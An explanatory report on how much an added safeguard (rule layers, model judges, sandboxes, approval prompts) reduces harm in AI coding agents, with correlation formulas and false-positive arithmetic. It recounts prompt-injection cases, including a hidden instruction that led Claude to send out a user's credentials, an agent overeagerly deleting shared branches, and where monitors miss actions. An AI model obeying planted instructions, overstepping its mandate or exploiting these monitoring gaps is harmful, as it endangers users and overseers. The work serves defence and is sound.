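# Estimating the marginal value of one more safeguard in AI agent systems

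## AI agents, their safeguards and what marginal value means

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools that let it carry out tasks. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. It can also delete the wrong files or send a password to a stranger. The people who build agents therefore add safeguards, which are components that block, flag or limit what the agent reads or does. They usually combine several. The marginal value of a safeguard is the change in expected harm and cost from adding it to a given system.

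Layering safeguards is widely recommended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection at once, as a core principle of risk management, and describes growing use of AI systems that combine filters and monitors. Estimates of what a single layer contributes are scarcer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The argument for layers is that their miss rates multiply. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. That holds only if the layers fail independently, and only measurement can show whether they do.

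### The model, the harness and the tool call

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything else. The AI company Anthropic makes the same distinction between its model, Claude, and Claude Code, the harness that gives Claude file access, a command line, memory and permission checks.

The model by itself only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as running a specific command. The harness decides whether to run each call and, if it does, adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session that starts with a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The first tool call runs the tests and returns three failures. Later calls read two files, edit one of them and run the tests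 again. When the tests pass, the model writes a closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends. Larger tasks chain dozens of calls.

The model can only output requests for actions, so every action passes through software that the builder controls. Prompt instructions influence what the model attempts but, according to Anthropic's documentation, do not change what the harness allows.

### One command and the places to stop it

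Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

A safeguard could have acted before the command existed, by screening what the agent reads. Files, web pages and tool output all enter the model's context, and a filter can scan them for planted instructions and attach a warning. Nobody had planted any instructions in this case, so even a perfect filter would have added no value.

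Once the model has proposed the command, fixed rules can check its text against patterns. A deny list blocks certain patterns and allows everything else, while an allowlist permits certain patterns and refuses or escalates the rest. A deny rule for remote branch deletion would have stopped the agent, but a rule against the better-known command for deleting files would not have.

A classifier, a model that judges the proposed action, can handle requests that no rule anticipated. It has to work out, for example, that a request to "clean up" did not authorise a mass deletion on a shared server, which is harder than recognising a deletion. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

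A sandbox restricts what a running command can reach, whatever the command looks like. In its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI separates the sandbox (what the agent can technically do) from the approval policy (when it must ask first). With network access switched off, the deletion command could not have reached the server. A text rule, by contrast, can miss what a script does. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule for a folder of secrets blocks the agent's own file tools and common shell commands, but a script that the agent runs can still write there unless the operating system prevents it.

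The harness can also pause and ask the user to approve a command, which protects the branches if the user reads the command and knows what it does. A second model can do this review instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and a reviewing agent examined the other 720. The reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three.

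Review afterwards comes too late to save the branches, but it might help security staff find the damage sooner or write a rule that prevents the next case. OpenAI (2026) keeps logs of prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests so that, when an alarm goes off, its security staff can reconstruct what the agent was trying to do.

The order of these checks affects what each can contribute. Anthropic warns developers that in Claude Code, a call that an allow rule approves never reaches the approval step. If the user has pre-approved every version-control command, asking for human approval doesn't protect any branch, even if the human is attentive.

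### Where dangerous actions come from

Anthropic names four sources. The branch deletion is an example of overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would have approved. An honest mistake looks similar from outside, but the agent has misjudged what its action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as its own. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports one such accident. Junctions are folders that redirect to other folders.

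In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack in which the titles of bug reports were enough to make a coding agent run shell commands. The remaining source is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not captured. That model was still working on tasks people had given it, so misaligned and overeager behavior can be hard to tell apart.

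The mix of sources matters because different safeguards stop different attacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt with a theft hidden among its setup steps, and the employee pasted it in. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Defences that check actions against the user's intent had no basis for blocking this, since the instruction came from the user. Only limits on the environment would have stopped it, by blocking connections to that address or access to the credentials file. For this kind of attack, adding a network restriction is worth a lot even in a system with excellent classifiers, while adding another classifier of the same sort is worth very little.

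### Miss rate, false-positive rate and base rate

Suppose a safeguard checks 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The numbers are invented.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Allowed | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that get through, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the safeguard blocks or flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all checked actions that are dangerous, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Because these rates have different denominators, a safeguard with a 1% false-positive rate can still block or flag more harmless actions than dangerous ones, as this one does (99 versus 90).

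A miss rate also depends on the actions used to measure it. For the classifier in auto mode, which stands in for a human approver in Claude Code, Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 17% represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product on 128 prompts that deliberately leave the task's target, reach or risk unclear. These three test sets are too different to expect the same miss rate from each. Anyone who borrows a published miss rate should first check whether the test cases resemble the dangerous actions their own system will meet.

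### Solo value and marginal value

All of these figures describe a safeguard on its own. Its solo miss rate leaves open how many of its catches are new.

Take 100 dangerous actions again. The existing stack catches 88 of them and misses 12. The new safeguard, tested alone, catches 90. Here are two ways in which the catches could line up:

| | Similar blind spots | Different blind spots |
|---|---|---|
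| Both catch | 88 | 80 |
| Only the existing stack catches | 0 | 8 |
| Only the new safeguard catches | 2 | 10 |
| Neither catches | 10 | 2 |

In both columns the existing stack scores 88 and the new safeguard scores 90. The new safeguard stops two more dangerous actions if its blind spots are similar to the stack's, leaving ten that get through, and ten more if they are different, leaving two. Testing each part alone can't distinguish these cases, but it does limit the possible gain. The new safeguard misses ten actions on its own, so it must catch at least two of the stack's 12 misses and could catch all 12. If the misses were independent, it would catch 90% of those 12, or about 11, which is close to the top of that range.

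The number that separates the columns is the conditional catch rate: of the dangerous actions the existing safeguards miss, the share that the new one catches. It is 2 of 12 (17%) in one column and 10 of 12 (83%) in the other. The joint miss rate, the share that gets past every safeguard, follows from it:

new joint miss rate = old joint miss rate × (1 − conditional catch rate)

So 12% falls to 10% or to 2%. Real additions can help less than either column shows. In a test in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), an extra pack of rules for cloud commands lowered a rule layer's solo miss rate by 20% but caught nothing that a stack of three model-based judges had missed.

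The comparison should also start from the system as people actually run it. Anthropic says that whether its classifier's 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". The classifier is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checked every command, because it replaces a better reviewer. Both kinds of user exist, though there may be fewer careful ones than approval prompts were designed for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed.

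A product's feature list is a poor guide to which safeguards are already active. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten types of security mechanism in 40 coding harnesses and confirmed 205 implementations, 109 of which are off until the user turns them on. Their benchmark runs the same tasks with a mechanism on and off while keeping the other security settings fixed, which is the comparison needed to estimate marginal value.

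### What an estimate has to include

The extra harm a new safeguard prevents depends on how many dangerous actions currently get through, how many of those it catches, and how bad they would have been. Deleting one production database does more harm than overwriting ten scratch files. The harm prevented also depends on what the agent does after the safeguard refuses an action, since it may find a safe way to finish the job or another route to the same damage.

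Extra false positives are the harmless actions that the new safeguard stops but the old stack would have let through. Because any single layer can stop a harmless action, adding a blocking layer can only raise the false-positive rate or leave it unchanged on the same traffic. Misses accumulate in the opposite way, since a dangerous action succeeds only if every layer lets it pass.

Once running, a safeguard uses computing power, adds delay and needs upkeep, and it can also make other safeguards less effective. Anthropic put its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. This contained the agent but, according to Anthropic, also blocked the monitoring software that corporate security teams use to watch their machines. An estimate of the virtual machine's marginal value therefore has to subtract the lost monitoring from the benefit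 of containment.

Adding a safeguard also changes how people behave, sometimes enough to reverse the sign of the estimate. Trębacz and colleagues report that when Codex kept stopping for approval, some users switched to a mode with no sandbox, and a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. An approval step that looks protective in a test can thus leave a system less protected than before. The effect on users can also be favourable. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, so users had far fewer to read.

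## What a new safeguard catches that the others miss

Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions could together miss anywhere from none to 10% of them, depending on how often both miss the same action.

### The joint miss rate of two safeguards

Both safeguards review the same dangerous actions, and each gets a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Over many actions, each safeguard's average score is its solo miss rate, p1 for the first and p2 for the second. The product of the two scores on an action is 1 only if both safeguards miss it, so the average product is the joint miss rate.

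If the misses are unrelated, that average is p1 × p2. Any gap between the real average and p1 × p2 is the covariance of the two scores, by definition. Covariance also equals the correlation, ρ (rho), times the standard deviations of the two scores, and a score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Together these steps give the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to stacked defences for language models:

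joint miss rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

When ρ is 0, the last term is zero, and multiplying the miss rates gives the probability that both safeguards miss an action. A positive ρ means the safeguards miss the same actions more often than expected by chance, and a negative ρ means each is more likely to catch an action when the other misses it.

Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions and ρ is 0.4. The first term is 1% and the second is 0.4 × 9%, or 3.6%, so the pair misses 4.6%, over four times what multiplying the two miss rates predicts. Dividing the joint miss rate by p1 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the conditional catch rate, which here is 1 − 4.6/10, or 54%. The new safeguard catches 90% of dangerous actions when tested alone, but only 54% of those that the existing one lets through. Adding it still lowers the overall miss rate from 10% to 4.6%.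 As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a positive correlation reduces the gain from a second safeguard but doesn't eliminate it, as long as the second blocks anything that the first lets through. The calculation also works with more than two safeguards if p1 is the joint miss rate of all those already in place.

The correlation ρ is easy to misread when the safeguards' miss rates differ. If one safeguard misses 10% and the other 50%, ρ cannot exceed 0.33, and at 0.33 every action that gets past the better safeguard also gets past the worse one. A value that looks like mild overlap can therefore mean the weaker safeguard adds nothing. The formula also assumes that both safeguards evaluate the same input, which is not the case if one layer rewrites a prompt before the next layer receives it.

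### A second judge or a set of rules

Yang measured these quantities on 1,119 agent actions from three collections. A safeguard should block 560 of them, including destructive commands and attempts to steal data, and only warn about another 180. The remaining 379 are harmless. The stack had one rule layer of 174 text patterns and four judges, which are general language models that read an action and return a verdict. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Yang hid the human-written descriptions of the actions from the judges because the descriptions of 126 of the 560 dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the danger. No attacker adapted to the safeguards during the study.

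Opus missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. Here is what happens when either Haiku or the rule layer joins it:

| Added to Opus | Misses alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Conditional catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 59 | 6 | 29 | 51% |
| Rule layer | 75 | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The rule layer is a worse safeguard than Haiku on its own, but adding it to Opus leaves a quarter as many misses as adding Haiku does. The correlation between the two judges' misses is about 0.43, while that between Opus's and the rule layer's is slightly below zero. Starting with Opus rather than Haiku matters little, since adding the rule layer to Haiku cut its misses from 59 to nine.

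Misses overlapped to a statistically significant degree in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs that combined a judge with the rule layer. When Yang later collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed model versions, Sonnet's misses dropped from 95 to 21, but the judges' misses still overlapped with one another and not with those of the rule layer. The pattern of overlap was more stable than the miss rates, at least for these safeguards.

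The 88% calls for caution because one of the three collections had been used to tune the rules, giving them an advantage they would lack in a new system. There were also too few joint misses to rule out some correlation, and a test that Yang specified before collecting the new verdicts failed to establish independence. The gap narrowed on another team's set of risky command-line snippets, where every safeguard missed most cases. On that set, the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap with the judges and independence from them.

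### Counting in independent layers

To put different stacks on one scale, Yang asks how many independent layers would produce the joint miss rate that a stack actually has. The answer is the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the solo miss rates, which for two safeguards is √(p1·p2). Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% and together missed 5.2%, which gives 1.32 layers. Opus and the rule layer were worth 2.06 layers. Across all pairs, two judges were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, and a judge with the rule layer between 1.80 and 2.13. All four judges together were worth 1.79 layers, but that figure is based on only five joint misses.

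The minimum score is above 1 when the safeguards' miss rates are unequal. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller solo rate, so the minimum is ln(smallest solo miss rate) ÷ ln(g). For safeguards that miss 10% and 50%, that is 1.54, even if the weaker one catches nothing new. A score therefore means little without its minimum. Yang also tested a weak list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions. When paired with a judge, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97, which looks close to full independence, but the minimums for those pairs were 1.83 to 1.88.

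### Solo scores and new catches

A more direct way to value a new safeguard is to count what it catches that the existing ones miss. Yang treated each possible trio of judges as the existing safeguards and counted how many of the trio's misses each candidate caught. The table adds up the counts for the four trios, so one action can be counted more than once. It has two columns of new catches because a safeguard could also return "review", which sends the action to a human.

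| Added to three judges | Solo miss rate (review counts as a miss) | New catches if review counts as a catch | New catches if review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 31 | 86 |
| Rule layer plus cloud rules | 11.1% | 31 | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% | 21 | 22 |
| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 9 |

Almost all of the cloud pack's improvement came from a collection of cloud and infrastructure commands, where it caught 17 more dangerous actions. Each of the four judges already caught all 17, so the pack mostly improved the rule layer on cases where the stack was already strong. This is a single pack, and rules written from a list of the stack's misses might do better.

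The list of 50 patterns had by far the worst solo score but caught a few actions that three judges had missed. The full rule layer caught far more, so these results don't show that weak safeguards make the best additions. The fourth judge had about the same solo miss rate as the rule layer, and with review counted as a miss, it added between zero and 13 catches, depending on which judge came last. The rule layer added at least 17 catches to every trio of judges.

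### When "send to a human" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while no other safeguard did so more than 17 times. Yang found that five conclusions reversed depending on whether "review" counted as a catch, and counting it favoured GPT-5.5 in all five.

The judge's miss rate was 1.4% under the generous count, which treats review as a catch, and 9.8% under the strict count, which treats review as a miss. It was the best judge under the generous count but an ordinary one under the strict count. Under the strict count, its correlations with the other judges were at least 0.33, up from 0.15 to 0.25, so its errors were no longer the most distinctive. The apparent benefit of pairing it with a judge from another company also fell by about half. As a fourth judge, it added 21 catches under the generous count, but eight of those were referrals for review.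 Pairs of a judge and the rule layer significantly outperformed pairs of judges in six of 12 comparisons under the generous count and in all 12 under the strict one.

The right count depends on what happens to the referral. If an agent runs overnight with nobody to answer, the strict column applies when the harness eventually lets the action run. A harness that holds the action until morning prevents the harm but causes a delay. If a reviewer is present, the referral's value equals the reviewer's chance of rejecting a dangerous action, and people can miss the same actions that a classifier misses. Yang's study had no human reviewers, so it provides both columns but no way to choose between them.

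### Judges from different companies

Yang also tried a judge from another company, a DeepSeek model, but it overlapped with the existing judges about as much as the two Claude models did with each other.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found similar overlap on a different task, in which judges pick the better of two responses and are scored against trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were about as correlated among frontier judges from different companies as among several Gemini models from Google.

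Hossain and colleagues also express a group of judges as an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·ρ̄)

Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, so they carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8.

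But more independence did not always mean better decisions. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was only 0.07, and a mixed group of 11 judges had an effective size of 3.8 independent votes, compared with 1.4 for the three frontier judges from different companies. Yet the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier judges reached 93.3%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that the best member of a nine-model panel outperformed the panel as a whole, which was worth about two independent votes.

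These studies combined judges by vote, so weak judges could outvote a strong one. That can't happen in a stack where any one judge can block an action, so the finding that one good judge beats a panel doesn't transfer directly to stacks. The correlations are still relevant.

There is also evidence in favour of mixing models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), adding a review by a different model helped more than repeating a review with the same one, but less than adding an independent reviewer would have. The material contained 150 known errors. One review from each of two different models found 85 in total, while two reviews by the same model found 64. Alone, the two different models had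 found 56 and 64, so independent reviewers with those detection rates would have found about 96 between them.

Even a different kind of model may make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised decision models on grading tasks and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. Yang measured the gap between language models and fixed text patterns, which differ much more in how they work, so a builder who swaps one model for another shouldn't expect the same benefit.

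### Shared mechanisms and hard cases

Safeguards can miss the same action because they work in similar ways or depend on the same component. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, gives the example of alarms, cameras and digital locks that all fail if their shared power supply fails. A harness bug that skipped every check for one type of tool call would have the same effect. *SAGE* (2026) notes that if there is a 1% chance of a fault that could defeat every layer at once, adding layers cannot justify a claim that the joint miss rate is below 1%.

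Safeguards that share nothing can also fail together because some actions are hard to judge. Software engineers learned this decades ago, when they hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. The method relied on independently written programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, then ran every version on a million random test cases. Twenty-three versions succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least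 two versions failed together, compared with about 126 tests if failures had been independent at the measured rates.

Four programmers made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails on a computer with limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong, and that ordinary testing removes the random mistakes and leaves the shared ones. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

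*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, notes that voting systems of three versions from this experiment were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. Some of these voting systems were worse than some single versions, so the average was a poor guide to any particular system.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically why independent work leads to joint failures. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

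joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Multiplying the failure rates of two unconnected programs gives the rate at which they fail together only if every input is equally difficult. In practice difficulty varies, so the joint failure rate will be higher. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which 99% of inputs are trivial and each of the rest defeats between 10% and 70% of programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying gives a joint failure rate of 0.0034%, but the correct rate is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. When one program fails, the input was probably one of the hard ones, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

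The model treats both programs as products of the same process, as if a builder drew two judges from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance:

joint failure rate = (average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

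If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the covariance is negative and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A text pattern and a language model could come close to this. A pattern matches a known dangerous command however innocent the surrounding text looks, while a model can detect a dangerous purpose in a command nobody thought to list. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that engineers have to measure how dependent the failures are, and can't assume a favourable value just because the methods look different.

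Yang tried to estimate how much of the overlap in the judges' misses came from difficulty. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many safeguards outside the pair missed it. This score explained 32% to 62% of the excess in joint misses, depending on which safeguards were used for the score and how review verdicts were counted. The rest could come from a shared mechanism or from difficulty that the score failed to capture.

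There was also no sign that the judges shared a weakness for disguised commands. If they did, two judges should have missed the same action more often when its command was disguised than when it was plain. They did so less often, though no pair of judges had more than three joint misses among the disguised commands. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who tested seven jailbreak defences against optimised attacks, also couldn't trace the overlap in their results to particular pairs of mechanisms.

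The cause of overlapping misses matters for deciding what to build next. If the safeguards share a weakness, a safeguard that works differently is needed, but if an action is hard for every available method to catch, the solution may be to limit the environment, such as by removing the agent's network access. The cause matters less for valuing an existing safeguard, because its conditional catch rate is the same whatever produced the overlap.

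### Competence on the cases that matter

Low correlation does not help if the new safeguard rarely recognises the danger. Yang's rule layer missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9%) in the cloud and infrastructure collection, which the default rules did not cover. It missed about 6% in each of the other two collections. Rules plus a judge beat pairs of judges in every comparison on one of those two collections under the strict count, but in only one of 12 comparisons on the cloud collection.

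A safeguard that fails independently of the existing one can still add less than a more accurate safeguard whose misses overlap heavily with it. In the pooled data, Opus misses 59 actions, and 29 of those also get past Haiku. If Opus were instead paired with a fully independent safeguard that had a 52.9% miss rate, about 31 would get through, slightly more than with Haiku. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where a second program written by a very different but less reliable method can leave a system worse off than one written by the better method.

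A safeguard can also be better at catching some kinds of danger than others. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard, a widely used content-safety classifier from Meta, as a check on agent behaviour. It missed 15% of a curated set of policy violations but 46% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents that use tools. It wrongly blocked about the same share of harmless cases in both tests, so a stricter setting in one of them doesn't explain the difference. For a builder who mainly wants to stop prompt injection, the 46% miss rate is the better starting estimate.

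## False positives and how they add up

Because any safeguard in a stack can block an action, false positives accumulate as a builder adds layers, while misses shrink. If k safeguards each block a share f of harmless actions, independently of one another, a harmless action gets past all of them with probability (1 − f)^k. The stack's false-positive rate is the remainder:

stack's false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k

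Five independent safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions and block 1% of harmless ones would together miss 0.001% of the dangerous actions but block 4.9% of the harmless ones.

Overlap between safeguards increases misses but reduces false positives. If all five safeguards block the same harmless actions, the stack's false positive rate stays at 1%, and if no two ever block the same one, it reaches 5%. Independence is therefore close to the worst case when the rates are low. The best addition would catch dangerous actions that the stack misses, while blocking only harmless actions that the stack already blocks. Builders have to measure overlap separately for dangerous and harmless actions. If any safeguard can block an action on its own, the stack's false positive rate is at least as high as its worst member's. In the seven-safeguard stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, the members'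 false refusal rates ranged from 8% to 39%.

### What each extra check costs

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off. Before the agent reads any files or messages, a language model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the tools the task should require. Ordinary code then compares every tool call with the plan. It can check whether the tool is on the list, whether the arguments fit the request (for example, that an email goes to the person the user named), and whether the steps come in the planned order. Shavit applied these checks to logged AgentDojo runs, in which planted instructions had often hijacked an older agent.

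| Checks in place | Attacks that succeed | Harmless calls flagged | Harmless tasks with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool list | 10.2% | 10.1% | 16.2% |
| Tool list and arguments | 5.5% | 17.3% | 32.9% |
| Full audit, including order | 3.3% | 25.0% | 40.4% |

The tool list accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. Going from the second version to the full audit lowered attack success by another 2.2 percentage points but raised the share of harmless tasks flagged by 7.5 points. The attack figures are somewhat optimistic, because replaying a log assumes that the agent finds no way around a blocked call.

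The logged agent was a GPT-4o model from 2024. When Shavit ran the same attack on GPT-5.2 with no defence, the attack failed in all 20 runs. The checks would have added little or no protection against this attack on the newer agent, but they could still have flagged harmless work. A safeguard can therefore keep producing false positives after improvements in the model have removed its benefits.

### From one action to a whole session

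The formula also applies to a session, with k as the number of actions. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode in March 2026, on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. In a session of 200 actions, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%. The average number of false blocks in such a session is 0.8.

The 55% figure rests on the assumption that each action has the same independent risk of a false block. False blocks probably cluster, because an agent that needs an unusual tool may call it repeatedly. If they came in groups of four, the average would still be 0.8 per session, but only 20% of sessions would contain any. Shavit's results show this clustering. The tool list flagged 10.1% of harmless calls, and AgentDojo runs are three to five calls long, so independent flags would have affected roughly 27% to 41% of tasks, but only 16.2% were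 affected.

The calculation can be compared with one figure from real use. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, have included a denial since mid-May, though some of those denials were presumably correct. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, sessions averaging about 26 actions would produce that figure. But Gusto's sessions may be short, its blocks may cluster, or the classifier may have changed since March. A builder who already has logs should count affected sessions directly, since the per-action rate alone doesn't determine how many sessions are affected.

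### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most of a safeguard's blocks can be mistaken if the base rate of harmful actions is low enough. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

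Axelsson then considered software that watches a small computer network for break-ins. He assumed a million log entries a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten entries, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the software recognised all 20 entries, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate would reduce the share of real alarms only from two thirds to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed break-ins, limit how useful such software can be.

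For an agent's safeguard, the same calculation is:

share of blocks that are correct = b·c ÷ (b·c + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a safeguard catches 83% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are dangerous and the safeguard stops 83 of them. It also stops about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 2% of its blocks are correct.

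A perfect catch rate would raise the share of blocks that are correct to only 2.4%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 4%. For half of all blocks to be correct, the safeguard could block no more than about one in 12,000 harmless actions. The base rate in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If one action in 100 were dangerous, about 68% of blocks would be correct.

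A safeguard added to existing ones produces more false positives per catch, because the others have already removed most of the dangerous actions. In the example, 17 dangerous actions remain among almost 996,000 harmless ones. A second safeguard that catches half of those 17 and blocks 0.4% of the remaining harmless actions would correctly block eight or nine actions and wrongly block nearly 4,000. That is about 470 false positives per catch, compared with 48 for the first safeguard. The second safeguard could still be worth adding if each catch prevents a disaster and each false positive causes a delay of a few seconds, but that decision should be based on its own ratio rather than the first safeguard's.

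### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's March 2026 design for auto mode reduces false positives at several points. A proposed tool call goes through these steps:

1. The harness allows calls that match a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, or that match the user's own allow rules. It sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one covering every Python command.
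2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, since the user can review those through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags the call, the model examines the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. It can uphold the flag or clear it.
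5. If the flag stands, the agent receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

At both stages, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor instructions planted in tool output could lead the classifier to approve an action.

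| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At a false positive rate of 8.5%, the fast filter would wrongly block an average of 17 actions in a session of 200, so it could hardly run alone. The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the filter's false flags, but it also cleared about 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions and 4% of those on data leaks.

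The second, reasoning stage sees only what the first has flagged, and the system blocks an action only when both agree. Adding the second stage can therefore only lower false positives and raise misses, whereas an ordinary added layer can block actions on its own. Whether that trade is good depends on the base rate of dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the reasoning stage would avoid about 7,800 false blocks for every extra overeager action it let through. That ratio is very rough, because the rise in the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% rests on about five of the 52 cases.

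Shavit tested a similar stage, in which a reasoning model reviewed the calls that the audit had flagged. The model cleared 23 of 73 harmless calls and only one of 238 malicious ones, and attack success did not change. It cleared more false positives per correct flag lost than auto mode did, but most of the false positives remained. No attacker in the test tried to persuade the reviewer, although attackers can influence the call arguments that it reads.

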